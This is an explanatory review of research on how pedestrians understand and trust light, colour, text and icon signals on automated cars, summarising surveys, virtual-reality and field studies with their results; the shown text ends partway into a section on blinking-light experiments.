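# How pedestrians understand and trust light signals on automated cars, and what added symbols or text change

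## What external displays on automated cars are meant to tell pedestrians

An external display is any light, screen, projection or sound on the outside of a vehicle used to communicate with people nearby. Carmakers and researchers have proposed these displays mainly for automated cars, which can drive themselves for part or all of a trip and so may have nobody at the wheel to wave a pedestrian across. Researchers call them external human-machine interfaces (eHMIs).

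An automated car with nobody in the driver's seat might slow near a person at the kerb on a street with no traffic lights, while a strip of light under its windscreen starts to pulse. The person has a few seconds to decide whether to cross, based on the slowing and the pulse. Adults have seen cars slow down thousands of times, but they have to learn what the pulse means.

### What pedestrians go on today

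Pedestrians mostly decide whether to cross by how fast a car is going, how far away it is, when it brakes and where it stops. For *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) watched 701 encounters between pedestrians and vehicles at six places in Leeds, Munich and Athens. Drivers flashed their lights twice and never honked, and only about 4% made a hand gesture. When asked afterwards what they had used to decide, about half of the pedestrians interviewed in Leeds and Athens said they had used nothing from the driver. Most of the roads had a 50 km/h limit, though, and the researchers expect more gesturing on slower streets and in standoffs where nobody knows who should go first.

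Many pedestrians believe they can make eye contact with drivers. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers*, AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues (2019) asked 357 people whether they try to do so before crossing, and 66% said yes. They then showed the participants photographs of an approaching car, taken in nine lighting conditions at distances from 5 to 30 metres. At 15 metres, 91% of the answers were that the participant could not see where the driver was looking. Most pedestrians have already decided whether to cross by the time a car is that close. The participants viewed still photographs on home computers, so the exact distances may not apply on a street. Over the session, the share of participants who believed that pedestrians can see through a windscreen fell from 79% to 53%. AlAdawy and colleagues suspect that people look at the car, see it slow down, and attribute this to eye contact.

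A pedestrian's look at the windscreen can affect the driver even when the pedestrian can't see anyone behind the glass. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of driverless cars* (Schwartz and Gronier, 2025) cites earlier research in which drivers approached a crossing faster and braked less gradually when they had made no eye contact with the pedestrian. The fourteen people in the study's own focus groups also put weight on cues from the driver. When the driver's seat is empty, nobody can respond to a look or give the occasional wave that settles who goes first. External displays are a proposed substitute for both the response and the wave.

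### Lights, screens and marker lamps

A light band is a strip of LEDs on the windscreen, grille, roof or body that signals by colour, rhythm or movement, like the pulsing strip in the example. Its signal is abstract, meaning that the viewer has to learn or guess the code without help from words or pictures. A screen can show text or a symbol, which is a picture with a conventional meaning, such as a walking figure or a raised hand. Carmona, Guindel and colleagues (2021), in *eHMI*, describe early examples of screens: Nissan put written messages on the windscreen of a concept car, and a Swedish company designed a smile that lit up on the grille when the car yielded, meaning that it slowed or stopped to let the pedestrian go first.

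The marker lamp shows only that the automated driving system is in control, not what the car will do. SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, has proposed a cyan lamp at the front of the car that stays lit while automated driving is active. *Principles for External Human–Machine Interfaces* (2023), a set of 17 recommendations from a German research project, describes the proposal and asks for a permanent signal of this kind on any car that no longer needs its driver to watch the road.

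### What a green light leaves open

If the strip in the example glows green, the pedestrian at the kerb has to work out four separate things, each with at least two sensible answers.

A light on an automated car could indicate the car's mode (the system is driving), its perception (the sensors have detected the pedestrian) or its intention (the car is going to yield). *External HMI for self-driving vehicles* (Faas, Mathis and Baumann, 2020) treated these as separate kinds of information in studying what pedestrians need. Knowing the mode explained the missing driver, and adding the intention brought a further improvement, but people saw the perception message as a gimmick. A green light could suggest either that the system is driving, since a green lamp on a machine usually means the machine is on, or that the car intends to yield. A pedestrian who mistakes the first meaning for the second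 will expect the car to stop when it is only running normally.

A light on an automated car could describe the car or instruct the pedestrian. A vehicle-centred (allocentric) message, such as "stopping", describes what the car is doing or will do, and the pedestrian has to work out how to respond. A pedestrian-centred (egocentric) message, such as "walk", is about what the pedestrian should do. Eisma, Reiff and colleagues (2021), in *External human-machine interfaces*, give a green light on the front of a car as an example of an ambiguous signal. It could mean that the pedestrian may cross, or that the car is about to carry on and the pedestrian should wait.

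Words can be ambiguous too, because pedestrians may read them as instructions or as descriptions of what the car is doing. Eisma and colleagues showed 103 students still pictures of a car with a word on its bumper and asked each time whether they could cross. When the word was STOP, most said no because they took it as an order to themselves. An earlier study by Fridman and colleagues found the opposite, as most people were ready to cross because they assumed the car was stopping.

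Everyone on the street can see a green strip on a car, including a driver waiting to turn and a second pedestrian on the far kerb, so it may be unclear whom the light addresses. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024), a review of encounters with more than one road user, draws on an earlier classification that separates mass from targeted communication and covers how clear the intended recipient is. A mass signal about the car's own behaviour is true for anyone who sees it, but permission to cross may be right for one person and dangerous for another. According to the German principles, people who wrongly think a signal is meant for them can end up in an accident.

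Finally, a green light may mean that the car has already stopped or that it is about to brake. The German principles allow a car to signal braking in advance if it brakes shortly afterwards, and they advise that a car that has signalled it will yield should keep yielding until the encounter is over. Pulsing lights can be ambiguous too. Lee and colleagues report that in one of their earlier experiments, people rated the same signal, a pulsing light with a fast sound, as the best one for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

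Even a pedestrian who knows that green means yielding, and that it refers to the car, can step out too early if the car has not yet begun to brake.

### Understanding, liking, trusting and crossing

Whether a display works depends on what the researcher measures. Comprehension is whether a person correctly states what the signal means or what the car will do next. Preference is whether they like the display. Trust is how far they are prepared to rely on the car or its signal. Crossing behaviour is what they do at the kerb. Laboratory studies usually measure it as willingness to cross, with participants indicating at each moment whether they would step out.

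People can do well on one of these and badly on another. Schwartz and Gronier's focus groups liked a green crossing projected onto the road, but that is not evidence that anyone would cross more safely in front of one. The eye-contact study shows how much people's accounts of their own decisions can differ from what they are able to see. A person may also understand a display perfectly but overtrust it, which means relying on it more than its accuracy warrants, for example by crossing on the signal without checking that the car is slowing.

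Even a single outcome can hide two measures. Eisma and colleagues asked their students to rate each message for clarity from 0 to 10, and they also calculated an objective score from the crossing decisions:

clarity (%) = 2 × |percentage answering "yes, I can cross" − 50|

The score measures how much people agree, whether or not they are right. It is 100 if everyone gives the same answer and 0 if the group splits evenly. If 95% of people said they could cross in front of a car that was going to keep driving, the message would score 90, the same as if 95% had read it correctly.

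In *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026) list 223 questions for evaluating these displays, grouped into seven categories. Ease of understanding is one category, and readability (whether people can make out the display at a distance, in rain or in strong sun) is another. They define ease of understanding as being clear to someone who meets the car for the first time, but score it by the share of pedestrians who understand the signal after nine encounters. This difference may hardly matter for a word, but it could determine whether an abstract light passes or fails.

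The setting of a study matters as much as the measure. In an online survey, people view pictures or videos of a car and say what they think the display means or whether they would cross. In virtual reality, participants stand at a simulated kerb and typically hold down a button for as long as they feel safe to cross. In a Wizard-of-Oz test, a hidden human drives a real car that appears to drive itself. One team used a right-hand-drive car with a dummy steering wheel on the left, so the person in the apparent driver's seat could ignore the road. Surveys reach the most people, but participants don't face a moving car. Wizard-of-Oz tests use a real car, but researchers can seldom let its display give a false signal to someone who is about to step out.

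### The size and shape of the research

In *Rethinking External Communication of Autonomous Vehicles*, Tran, Dey and Tomitsch (2026) give the broadest review of the field, covering 620 publications from 2014 to 2025. They searched four databases in July 2025, screened 1,961 unique records and kept 512, then added 108 from the reference lists of earlier reviews. Tran coded every paper by hand for display type, road users and topic. The review covers only English-language, peer-reviewed work, so it probably misses much of what companies have tried, especially in China.

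Output was close to nothing before 2017 and has run at roughly 90 to 100 papers a year since 2019. Pedestrians are the road users in 424 of the papers, and passenger cars are the vehicle in 407. The counts by type of display and by topic look like this:

| What the papers study | Number of papers |
|---|---|
| Lights (bands, body lighting, brake lights at the front, marker lamps) | 163 |
| Screens and panels | 153 |
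| Human-like features, such as eyes or faces | 47 |
| Sound | 44 |
| Projection onto the road | 37 |
| The car's motion cues | 88 |
| Patterns and rhythms of light signals | 25 |
| Malfunctions, misleading signals and overtrust | 14 |
| Familiarity and repeated exposure | 13 |
| Cars already in service or on-road testing | 10 |

Lights are the most studied type of signal, even though reviewers agree that they are abstract and that people have to learn them in advance. Only 13 papers have familiarity or repeated exposure as a topic. This count is a rough guide, because a paper coded under lights may still include a learning phase, but researchers have clearly put far more work into designing signals than into studying what happens after people have seen them a few times.

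Tran and colleagues compared the conclusions of 55 earlier reviews and classifications. The reviews broadly agree that pedestrians and automated cars need some form of interaction, and that messages should be vehicle-centred, meaning that they describe the car. They recommend this mainly because an instruction to walk may be wrong for one of several pedestrians who can all see it, while a description of the car leaves less room for misunderstanding. This recommendation conflicts with some evidence on comprehension. In the experiment by Eisma and colleagues, WALK and DON'T WALK got higher clarity ratings than the other messages and produced faster and more uniform decisions than BRAKING. The participants were students looking at still pictures with one car in view, where the concern about several pedestrians does not arise, so the two findings can both be right.

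Tran and colleagues found no agreement on whether cars need explicit displays. Some reviewers hold that people expect a replacement for the social signals of a human driver, and others that the car's motion is enough. Tran and colleagues think the better question is when a display helps, for whom, and in what form.

The reviewers also considered a meta-analysis, which would have statistically combined the results of many studies into one estimate, but decided it was not feasible. Studies used the same label for measures taken in different ways. Their settings ranged from virtual reality to road trials, and the setting alone can change the outcome. Virtual-reality studies tend to clearly favour displays, while physical prototypes and Wizard-of-Oz tests give more mixed results. Many papers left out effect sizes or reported only what participants had said. Pooling such results would have introduced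 bias, so the review gives no overall figure for how much any kind of display improves comprehension, trust or safety.

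## Online surveys in which people rated light, symbol and text displays

Researchers have gathered their largest samples on external displays through online surveys. Crowdsourcing sites pay participants a small sum, so a team can compare dozens of designs cheaply. In *To Walk or Not to Walk*, Fridman, Mehler and colleagues (2017) showed 200 people 30 animated designs, each laid over the same photograph of a car approaching a crosswalk, and asked whether it was safe to cross. The graduate students who drew the designs meant 20 of them as a clear "walk". For six of those, at least 80% of participants gave the intended answer. For eight, more than half were unsure or took the message to mean "don't walk". Participants had unlimited time and presumably no distractions, so Fridman and colleagues think the results may be close to a best case.

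### Clarity ratings for carmakers' designs

Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2019), in *Survey on eHMI concepts*, applied the same method to designs that companies had already published. They collected 28 images, videos and patent drawings of 22 designs from firms such as Mercedes-Benz, Ford, Volvo and Google. In October 2018 they paid people 25 cents each to go through all 28. After removing careless and incomplete answers, they had 1,466 respondents from 72 countries, 620 of them in Venezuela. Respondents rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that the car's instructions were clear to them, then wrote what message they thought the car was showing.

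Designs with text generally got the highest clarity ratings, and the top four all contained words that mention or address the pedestrian. The highest-rated was a video of a Daimler concept car that shows "go ahead" on its bumper while its headlights turn into animated eyes. The other three were a still picture of the "go ahead" sign and two signs from the start-up drive.ai, "Safe to Cross" and "Waiting for You to Cross". Respondents from English-speaking countries rated the text designs higher than other respondents did, but both groups rated text highest.

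The clearest design without words was a zebra crossing that a Mercedes-Benz concept car projects onto the road. A video of it received an average rating of 4.33, slightly below the 4.43 for the "go ahead" picture. Bazilinskyy and colleagues attribute its score to most people already knowing what a zebra crossing means.

Light-based designs did much worse. One of them, Ford's, was a white bar of light above the windscreen that moved inwards and outwards as the car approached and stopped. Some respondents did not recognise the lights as messages and took them for sensors that the car uses to detect people. The word "sensor" appeared in 1,591 of the 41,048 written answers, mostly for designs without text and especially for lights. For some designs, as many as 8% of respondents wrote about sensors or scanning.

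A Mitsubishi Electric projection that warns of an opening car door was the least clear design, perhaps because cars today don't give this warning. The Swedish smiling grille ranked 14th as a video and lower as a still picture.

The ranking partly reflects how well each company presented its idea, because the researchers used the original publicity material. A video that shows a pedestrian crossing safely gives away the answer, which may have helped the winning Daimler video. This can't explain the whole pattern, though, because Ford's videos also showed people crossing and light-based designs still scored poorly. A bigger problem is that the survey measured how clear a design seemed, not whether people understood it. A rating of 5 meant only that the respondent felt sure, and the researchers counted the words in the written answers but did not check whether the answers were correct.

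### What people make of a plain green or red light

In their second survey, Bazilinskyy and colleagues showed every display on the bumper of the same photographed car. The display read WALK, DON'T WALK, WILL STOP or WON'T STOP, or had no text, and each version appeared in green, white and red. Participants answered yes, no or not sure to the question "Would you feel safe to cross in front of the car ..." The researchers kept 1,319 of the 2,000 participants, excluding the others mainly because they had misidentified the display's colour more than three times out of 15. The table gives the percentage who answered yes.

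| Display | Green | White | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| WALK | 85.6 | 80.7 | 63.8 |
| WILL STOP | 69.5 | 66.2 | 56.9 |
| Plain light, no text | 24.7 | 14.7 | 19.6 |
| DON'T WALK | 20.4 | 18.5 | 18.7 |
| WON'T STOP | 19.1 | 19.1 | 16.6 |

For all five displays, more people felt safe to cross with green than with red, so on balance they read the colour as they would read a pedestrian traffic light. If they had taken the colour as a signal to the car, fewer would have felt safe with green than with red.

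The researchers did not ask whether respondents took the colour to refer to themselves or to the car, so the number who read it each way is unknown. For the plain green light, 25% said they would feel safe, 48% said they would not and 28% were not sure. About 20% said they would feel safe in front of a car showing DON'T WALK in green, which suggests that some people had misread the question or tend to answer yes to everything. The figure for the plain green light was only about five percentage points higher, so the light itself persuaded hardly anyone that it was safe to cross.

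In the written comments, one respondent wondered whether a red light meant that the car had come to a complete stop. Others thought it meant that they should stop, and one asked, "For whom is red?"

Colour mattered more when the display also had words. Changing WALK from green to red cut the share of people who felt safe by 22 percentage points, while the same colour change to DON'T WALK made a difference of less than two points. Most people won't step in front of an approaching car without a reason, so DON'T WALK worked in any colour. They needed convincing to cross, and WALK was less convincing in red.

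In *Which of 729 Colors Is Best for Signaling 'Please (Do not) Cross'?* (2020), the same researchers looked for a better colour by lighting the panel on the car's bumper in 729 colours, made from nine levels each of red, green and blue. Each participant rated how intuitive 100 randomly chosen colours were, from 0 to 100. In one experiment, 1,444 people rated the colours as a signal for "please cross", and in another, 1,326 people rated them for "please do NOT cross".

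Shades close to pure green had median ratings of around 90 for "please cross". Red was rated lowest for this message but had the widest spread of ratings, perhaps because some people saw it as a brake light on the front of the car. Red was rated highest for "do not cross", with a median of up to 89, but people again disagreed widely, and some thought green was the natural colour for this message.

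The split is easier to see among the 871 people who took part in both experiments. Most agreed that green suited "please cross". For "do not cross", many chose red and a smaller but substantial group chose green, presumably because they took green to mean that the car was about to go. The researchers plotted the two groups but did not count them.

A plain green light works reasonably well as a signal that a car is yielding, provided people recognise it as a signal. A plain red light is a poor warning, since someone who mistakes it for a brake light may step in front of a car that isn't going to stop. The researchers advise against both red and green for "do not cross" and suggest a neutral colour such as amber, purple or cyan.

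*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) tested displays in virtual reality, a more realistic setting than an online survey. Its 32 participants crossed in front of cars whose linked displays gave unified information. The displays made them feel safer and cross more cautiously, but red caused trouble here too, leading to confusion and discomfort.

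### Which words work best

Respondents in the second Delft survey also found an instruction to the pedestrian more convincing than a statement of what the car would do. When the text was green, 86% felt safe to cross with WALK and 70% with WILL STOP.

Eisma and colleagues tracked students' eyes as they responded to words on a car. Before most of the pictures, the students also had to memorise two or five digits, to imitate the mental load of a busy street. When they rated the words afterwards, DON'T WALK averaged 9.1 out of 10, WALK 8.7, DRIVING 7.6, BRAKING 7.2, GO 6.7 and STOP 5.8. DON'T WALK took the most eye movements to read but was among the messages that students answered fastest. The memory task hardly changed the students' decisions but made them respond faster, perhaps because they wanted to type in the digits before they forgot them.

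One explanation is that a pedestrian can just follow an instruction, but has to take the car's perspective to use a description. Another is that BRAKING is vague, because a car may brake without intending to stop for anyone. The experiment can't fully separate the two. But perspective is not the only factor, because DRIVING also describes the car, and the students answered it faster and more uniformly than BRAKING.

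A much larger test of wording supports the second explanation. Bazilinskyy, Dodou and de Winter (2022), in *Crowdsourced Assessment of 227 Text-Based eHMIs for a Crossing Scenario*, collected 47 messages from earlier work, translated them into Spanish and added many variants. Each participant saw 80 of the 227 messages and used a slider from 0 to 100 to indicate whether they would cross in front of a car displaying each one. The researchers kept data from 908 of the 1,438 participants.

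CONTINUE PLEASE did the most to encourage people to cross, followed by PASS PLEASE, YOU CAN CONTINUE and CROSS PLEASE. DO NOT WALK PLEASE did the most to keep them on the kerb. Pedestrian-centred messages were more persuasive overall than vehicle-centred ones, which describe the car. But I AM ACCELERATING was the second most effective message for stopping people, and VEHICLE STOPS ranked only just below WALK and above GO AHEAD, an instruction Daimler had used on its concept car. VEHICLE SLOWS DOWN averaged 52, which is close to no guidance. Vehicle-centred messages seem to work well when they make clear what the car will end up doing.

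Messages can score near the middle of the scale for two reasons. Most participants rated YIELDING (46) and I SEE YOU (52) fairly close to the middle, so they understood that the car was slowing or had noticed them but were not sure that they could go. Individual ratings of WON'T GO (48) and WILL NOT GO (49) varied much more. Some people took these phrases as a reason to cross and others as a reason to wait. The researchers attribute this to the negative wording and the missing subject, since WON'T GO could refer to either the car or the pedestrian.

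They also fitted an equation for how long people took to answer the English messages:

median response time (ms) = 3,911 + 59.3 × number of characters − 245 if the message is pedestrian-centred

Each extra character added about 59 milliseconds to response time, so addressing the pedestrian saved about as much time as cutting four characters. The response times themselves are much too long to represent those on a real street, partly because participants had to move a slider.

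Symbols show a similar gap between instructions and descriptions. In *External Human-Machine-Interfaces on Automated Vehicles*, Weiß, Eisele and Petzoldt (2022) of the Technical University of Dresden repeated the experiment by Eisma and colleagues with icons in place of words. They designed one icon that addressed the pedestrian, one that described the car and one that could do either. Each icon appeared normally when the car was yielding and crossed out when it was not. The researchers used three rounds of pretesting to try to make the icons equally easy to understand. In the online experiment, 85 participants saw the icons on a still picture of a car and decided whether they could cross.

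The table shows the results, using the same 0-to-100 score for agreement as Eisma and colleagues.

| Icon | Clarity score, yielding | Clarity score, not yielding | Response time, yielding | Response time, not yielding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian-centred | 95 | 93 | 1.7 s | 2.0 s |
| Vehicle-centred | 51 | 40 | 2.6 s | 3.1 s |
| Ambiguous | 22 | 17 | 2.3 s | 3.0 s |

A score of 40 means that answers split about 70 to 30. If the majority was right, about three people in ten thought they could cross when the icon was meant to warn them that the car would not yield. Even after pretesting, it was hard to draw an icon that described the car's intention. The yielding versions also had better ratings and response times, and Weiß and colleagues advise caution with any display that tells people the car will not yield. Their non-yielding icons were all crossed out, so participants had to work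 out what the icon meant and then reverse it, as they did with WON'T GO. The result may therefore be due more to negation than to warnings in general.

### From clarity ratings to the kerb

Clarity ratings are more useful for ruling out a design than for approving one. If people can't make sense of a light at a computer with no time limit, they are unlikely to do better when they first see it on a street. A high rating shows that people can read the display once they look at it, but not that they will look or act on what they read. Fridman and colleagues describe a test by Clamann and others of a mock automated van with a large screen that showed a walking figure, with or without a line through it. Many participants said that automated cars would need displays, but most appeared to ignore the screen and judge the gap and the van's speed.

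Still pictures also leave out the car's movement, which is the information pedestrians use most. A viewer who sees BRAKING on a photographed car can't tell whether it is slowing down. The word might be much clearer on a car that was visibly slowing. The Delft photograph also showed a person in the driver's seat, so the respondents weren't looking at an empty car.

Bazilinskyy, Kooijman and colleagues (2021), in *How should external human-machine interfaces behave?*, addressed the first of these problems by replacing the photographs with short videos. An animated car with nobody inside approached at 50 km/h, and in the yielding videos it started to brake 35 metres from the viewer. The 1,434 participants held down a key for as long as they felt safe to cross. Each saw about 40 of the 276 videos, which varied the message, its colour, its position on the car and when it came on.

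When the car yielded, people felt safest with WALK, then WILL STOP, then a plain bar of light, the same order as in the still-picture surveys. A green bar still made them feel safer than a display that stayed off, so the plain light did better here than in the photographs. When the car did not yield, red text and a red bar had about the same effect, and neither differed much from no display, presumably because participants could already tell what they needed to know from the approaching car.

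The researchers also found no significant difference between cyan and green in the videos, although many designers favour cyan because it has no meaning in traffic. This may be because they used aquamarine, a greenish shade, since pure cyan had a neutral rating of 55 for "please cross" in the 729-colour experiment. If pedestrians do confuse the two colours on the street, that would be a problem for SAE's proposed cyan marker lamp, which stays lit even when the car is not going to stop.

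The video experiment supports the ranking of messages, but not an estimate of how many people would actually step into the road, because participants risked nothing by holding down a key.

### Whether to instruct the pedestrian or describe the car

These results conflict with the usual advice to designers. Tran and colleagues found that reviewers want displays to inform people about the car rather than tell them what to do, even though some evidence shows that pedestrians prefer instructions. Some companies agree with the reviewers. Volvo, as quoted by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, considers it "important that we do not instruct others what to do next".

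The main arguments for instructions are that people respond to them faster and fewer people misread them. Pedestrians are also used to instructions in traffic, since drivers wave them across and pedestrian lights show a green walking figure. An instruction that everyone understands immediately might prevent some mistakes that a vaguer message would cause.

One argument against displays that tell pedestrians what to do is that a WALK meant for one person could send another into the road. Even the intended person may walk into the path of a second car coming from the other direction. If that person is hurt, the maker of the first car may face a legal claim for having told them to go. Instructions also need more from the technology, because the car has to detect a pedestrian before it can address one, but it can show BRAKING without detecting anyone.

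Displays on automated cars are only partly comparable to traffic lights. A green walking figure at a traffic light is usually safe to follow because the same system shows a red light to the drivers who would cross the pedestrian's path. A display on an automated car can signal only that this one car will stop. The controlled surveys can't test how much this difference matters, because they showed only one approaching car at a time.

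Eisma and colleagues suggest replacing WALK with SAFE TO CROSS, but only when the car's sensors cover the whole surroundings and confirm that the road is clear. SAFE TO CROSS was also among the most persuasive phrases in the 227-text study. When the sensors can't see everything, Bazilinskyy and colleagues recommend a message that acknowledges the pedestrian or describes the car and lets the pedestrian decide. They warn that CROSS PLEASE is so convincing that it could be dangerous if people follow it without checking the road. The high ranking of VEHICLE STOPS suggests another option, a message that describes the car but makes the outcome clear.

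Newer experiments use streets where the objection to instructions applies. *Are eHMIs always helpful?* (2026) reports an experiment that tracked people's eyes as they crossed streets with several lanes in virtual reality. It compared instructions such as "Walk" with descriptions such as "Braking", and looked at what happens when displays on different cars conflict.

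## How untrained people read blinking, pulsing and moving lights

People in the online surveys knew they were judging a light and could look at it for as long as they liked. For *Effects of a light-based communication approach as an external HMI*, Hensch, Neumann and colleagues (2019) instead tested light signals on passing pedestrians. Over three days in June 2018, they drove a Ford van around a car park between the cafeteria and the rest of the campus at Chemnitz University of Technology in Germany. On some drives a seat suit hid the driver, so the van appeared to drive itself. Interviewers spoke to 173 pedestrians right after the van came into view.

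### A light bar in a car park

The van had a bar of 12 cyan LEDs on its roof. A steady light (automation mode) meant that the van was driving itself, a flashing light (starting mode) meant that it was approaching, and a light that swept along the bar (crossing mode) meant that the pedestrian could cross in front of it. On some drives the bar stayed dark. Each pedestrian saw only one version, and the interviewers asked what the light meant before they explained anything.

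Most people (89%) had seen the light, but few knew what it was for. The table shows what 137 of them thought it meant. Some gave more than one answer.

| What people thought the light meant | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No idea | 52 | 38% |
| Warning or caution | 30 | 22% |
| Police | 22 | 16% |
| Attention | 12 | 9% |
| An emergency vehicle of some kind | 11 | 8% |
| An automated or driverless vehicle | 10 | 7% |
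| Looking for obstacles | 8 | 6% |

Only ten people mentioned an automated vehicle, which was the correct answer for the steady light. Hensch and colleagues list every meaning that at least 5% of people gave, and "you can cross" is not among them, so at most six people gave it. They pooled the answers for the three signals, so the answers don't show whether people read the flashing light differently from the sweeping one, but the ratings suggest they did not. Even after the interviewers had explained the intended meaning, people rated the comprehensibility of their signal at an average of only 3.16 out of 7, with almost no difference between the three patterns.

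The colour and position of the bar probably influenced people more than its rhythm. One person spoke of "this blue caution light", and emergency vehicles in Germany carry blue lights on the roof. Cyan may have no meaning of its own in traffic, but on a roof it seems close enough to blue to suggest an emergency vehicle. When the interviewers asked for better designs, 17% of people wanted a different colour, 10% suggested text and 7% suggested icons.

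Also, 86% did not believe the light was meant for them. That matters little for a light that only shows the van's state, but the sweeping light was supposed to signal to one pedestrian that it was safe to cross.

People also rated their trust after the explanation, so the ratings reflect trust in a light whose meaning they had just learned. Trust averaged 4.01 out of 7, the middle of the scale, regardless of the light's pattern. People felt fairly safe (5.17 out of 7), though mostly for reasons unrelated to the light. A quarter saw no hazard, 19% mentioned the van's low speed, and 17% did not feel that they had interacted with the van. The light made 9% feel safer because it signalled the van's presence, and 7% feel less safe because it confused them.

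People felt slightly safer when the driver was not hidden under a suit, but the difference was clear only with the flashing light. When the driver was hidden, only 59% believed the van was driving itself. Only 52% noticed the driver when he or she was in plain view, perhaps because of glare on the windscreen. Many people in the two groups therefore had much the same experience.

Participants still liked the idea of light signals on automated cars, rating their usefulness at 5.80 out of 7, but they rated the signal they had just seen at 4.01. A survey about only the general idea would not have shown this difference.

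Cameras in the van also recorded which way 1,526 pedestrians turned their heads. The researchers excluded people whose heads they could not see clearly and those who had looked at the van all the time or never, then compared the remaining 389. These people looked at the van for longer when the light flashed or swept than when it was steady or off, and a steady light drew no more looks than an unlit one. This is a problem for designers in the United States, where the rules require most car lamps to burn steadily. Most of the people interviewed had noticed the light but could not say what it meant.

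### Matching patterns to messages

To find out whether different signals suggest different meanings, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2019, *Understanding the Messages Conveyed by Automated Vehicles*) asked 20 people in Leeds, whose average age was 27, about each meaning separately. Two of the signals ranked among the three best for both "I am giving way" and "I will start moving".

The participants judged ten signals on a virtual car. Most signals used either a cyan light band along the front and sides or a single cyan lamp near the mirror. The others were flashing headlights, beeps, and a light band combined with beeps. In one task, participants in a virtual-reality headset saw two cars side by side and picked the one that better conveyed a given message. In the other, they rated on a screen how well each signal conveyed each message, from 1 to 6. The table gives the average ratings.

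| Signal | "I am in automated mode" | "I am giving way" | "I will start moving" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light band, slow pulse (0.4 per second) | 5.33 | 3.93 | 3.33 |
| Light band, fast pulse (2 per second) | 4.20 | 4.58 | 4.25 |
| Light band, filling from front to back | 4.13 | 2.69 | 3.18 |
| Light band, filling from back to front | 4.08 | 2.75 | 3.60 |
| Single lamp, slow pulse | 5.00 | 2.24 | 1.82 |
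| Single lamp, fast pulse | 4.12 | 2.80 | 3.00 |
| Flashing headlights | 1.82 | 4.18 | 3.39 |
| Slow beep | 2.19 | 2.43 | 2.50 |
| Fast beep | 2.92 | 3.79 | 4.40 |
| Light band, fast pulse, with fast beep | 3.08 | 4.57 | 5.38 |

The slow pulse on the light band was the best match for "I am in automated mode". Its ratings averaged 5.33 and varied fairly little (standard deviation 0.89). Lee and colleagues think road users prefer a calm signal when nobody has to change what they are doing.

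The fast pulse on the light band scored above 4 on a six-point scale for all three messages, so it did little to help people tell them apart. Its ratings for "I am giving way" also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.73. Lee and colleagues suspect that people read a fast pulse as "be aware" or "I am about to change my behaviour", but a pedestrian would need to respond in opposite ways depending on which change the car was about to make.

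The light bands that filled up gradually conveyed "I am giving way" poorly. Each fill took three seconds, which Lee and colleagues think was too long because people could recognise a pulse much sooner.

In the paired comparisons, flashing headlights were the clear favourite for "I am giving way", although they were not significantly better than the fast-pulsing band, with or without the beep. The ratings for this message did not differ significantly between any of the signals. The ratings are also rough, because a technical fault lost some answers and each average rests on only 11 to 18 people. The task in Leeds was easier than the one in the Chemnitz car park, because people in Leeds were given the message and only had to judge how well the light fitted it, while those in Chemnitz had to come up with a meaning themselves.

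Park, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Light-Based External Human-Machine Interfaces*, ran a similar matching test at Yonsei University in Seoul with 40 people, whose average age was 25. They took out colour altogether and compared four animations below the headlamps:

- a sweep in two opposite directions
- a bar that grew and shrank
- a light that flickered on and off
- a light that pulsed by fading in and out

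Participants rated how intuitively each animation conveyed that the pedestrian goes first (WALK or BRAKING) and that the car goes first (DON'T WALK or DRIVING).

The flickering light scored highest for "pedestrian first", averaging 4.66, and lowest for "car first", averaging 3.34. Of the 40 people, 32 ranked it first, mainly because it was familiar and clear. The pulsing light was ranked last by 22 people, who found it obscure and slow. Park and colleagues say only that their flickering light turns on and off at a certain frequency, so it is hard to compare with the pulses in Leeds.

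Sweeping lights have the least settled meaning. In Chemnitz a sweep was meant to tell pedestrians to cross, but in Seoul it was the animation that people matched most closely to "car first". The preference was weak, at 3.94, and the sweep was also the most distracting of the four animations. The direction of the sweep doesn't seem to help either. *Color and Animation Preferences for a Light Band eHMI* (Dey, Habibovic and colleagues, 2020) reports an online survey of 400 people about the colours and animations a car might use to show that it is yielding. According to *A Study on the Effects of the Dynamic Features of Light-Based eHMI* (Xiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), that survey found no significant difference in intuitiveness between lights that swept inwards, outwards or in both directions in turn. Colour influenced people more than animation did, and they preferred a light that changed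 uniformly along its whole length to one that moved sideways.

There is less evidence on light patterns for a car that won't stop. Johannsen, Waldmann and colleagues (2025), in *How Pedestrians like Automated Vehicles to Communicate via Light-Based eHMIs*, held focus groups using a Volkswagen Multivan. Participants preferred an animated light when the vehicle stops, but had no clear preference when it does not. These preferences don't show whether a pedestrian who had never seen the van would know if it was going to stop.

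### What a blink already means on ordinary cars

Part of the difficulty is that people already know several meanings for a blinking light on a car. One blinking lamp at the corner means the car is about to turn. When the lamps on both sides blink together, the car has usually stopped somewhere awkward or its driver is warning of a hazard. Flashing lights on the roof belong to police cars and ambulances. Drivers also flash their headlights to warn people or to let them go first.

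People work out what a light signal means from the lamp's position and colour and from what the car is doing. Lee and colleagues give the example of flashing headlights at a junction, which may mean "do not step out in front of me" if the car is approaching fast and "I am yielding" if it is slowing down. Britain's Highway Code tells drivers to flash their headlights only to let others know they are there, yet the participants in Leeds thought flashing headlights were a good way for a car to show that it was giving way.

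A light band on the roof or grille has no established position or context to help people interpret it, so they tend to give it the meaning of the familiar light it most resembles. In Chemnitz this was often a police car's light, and in the Delft surveys it was often a sensor's. Pedestrians have to rule out all the familiar meanings before they can read a blink as the new signal its designer may have intended, and they may have only a few seconds to do so.

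People also have to see at least one cycle of a blinking light before they can tell how fast it is blinking. If a designer uses one rhythm for "driving" and another for "yielding", pedestrians have to see enough of the new rhythm to notice the change.

### Fast lights and the decision to cross

Xiao and colleagues tested whether people decide differently when a light blinks faster. They filmed a Volkswagen SUV driving towards the camera and edited a white light onto its front. The light either flashed on and off or swept outwards from the middle. Each pattern came in two sizes and two speeds (two or four cycles per second), making eight designs.

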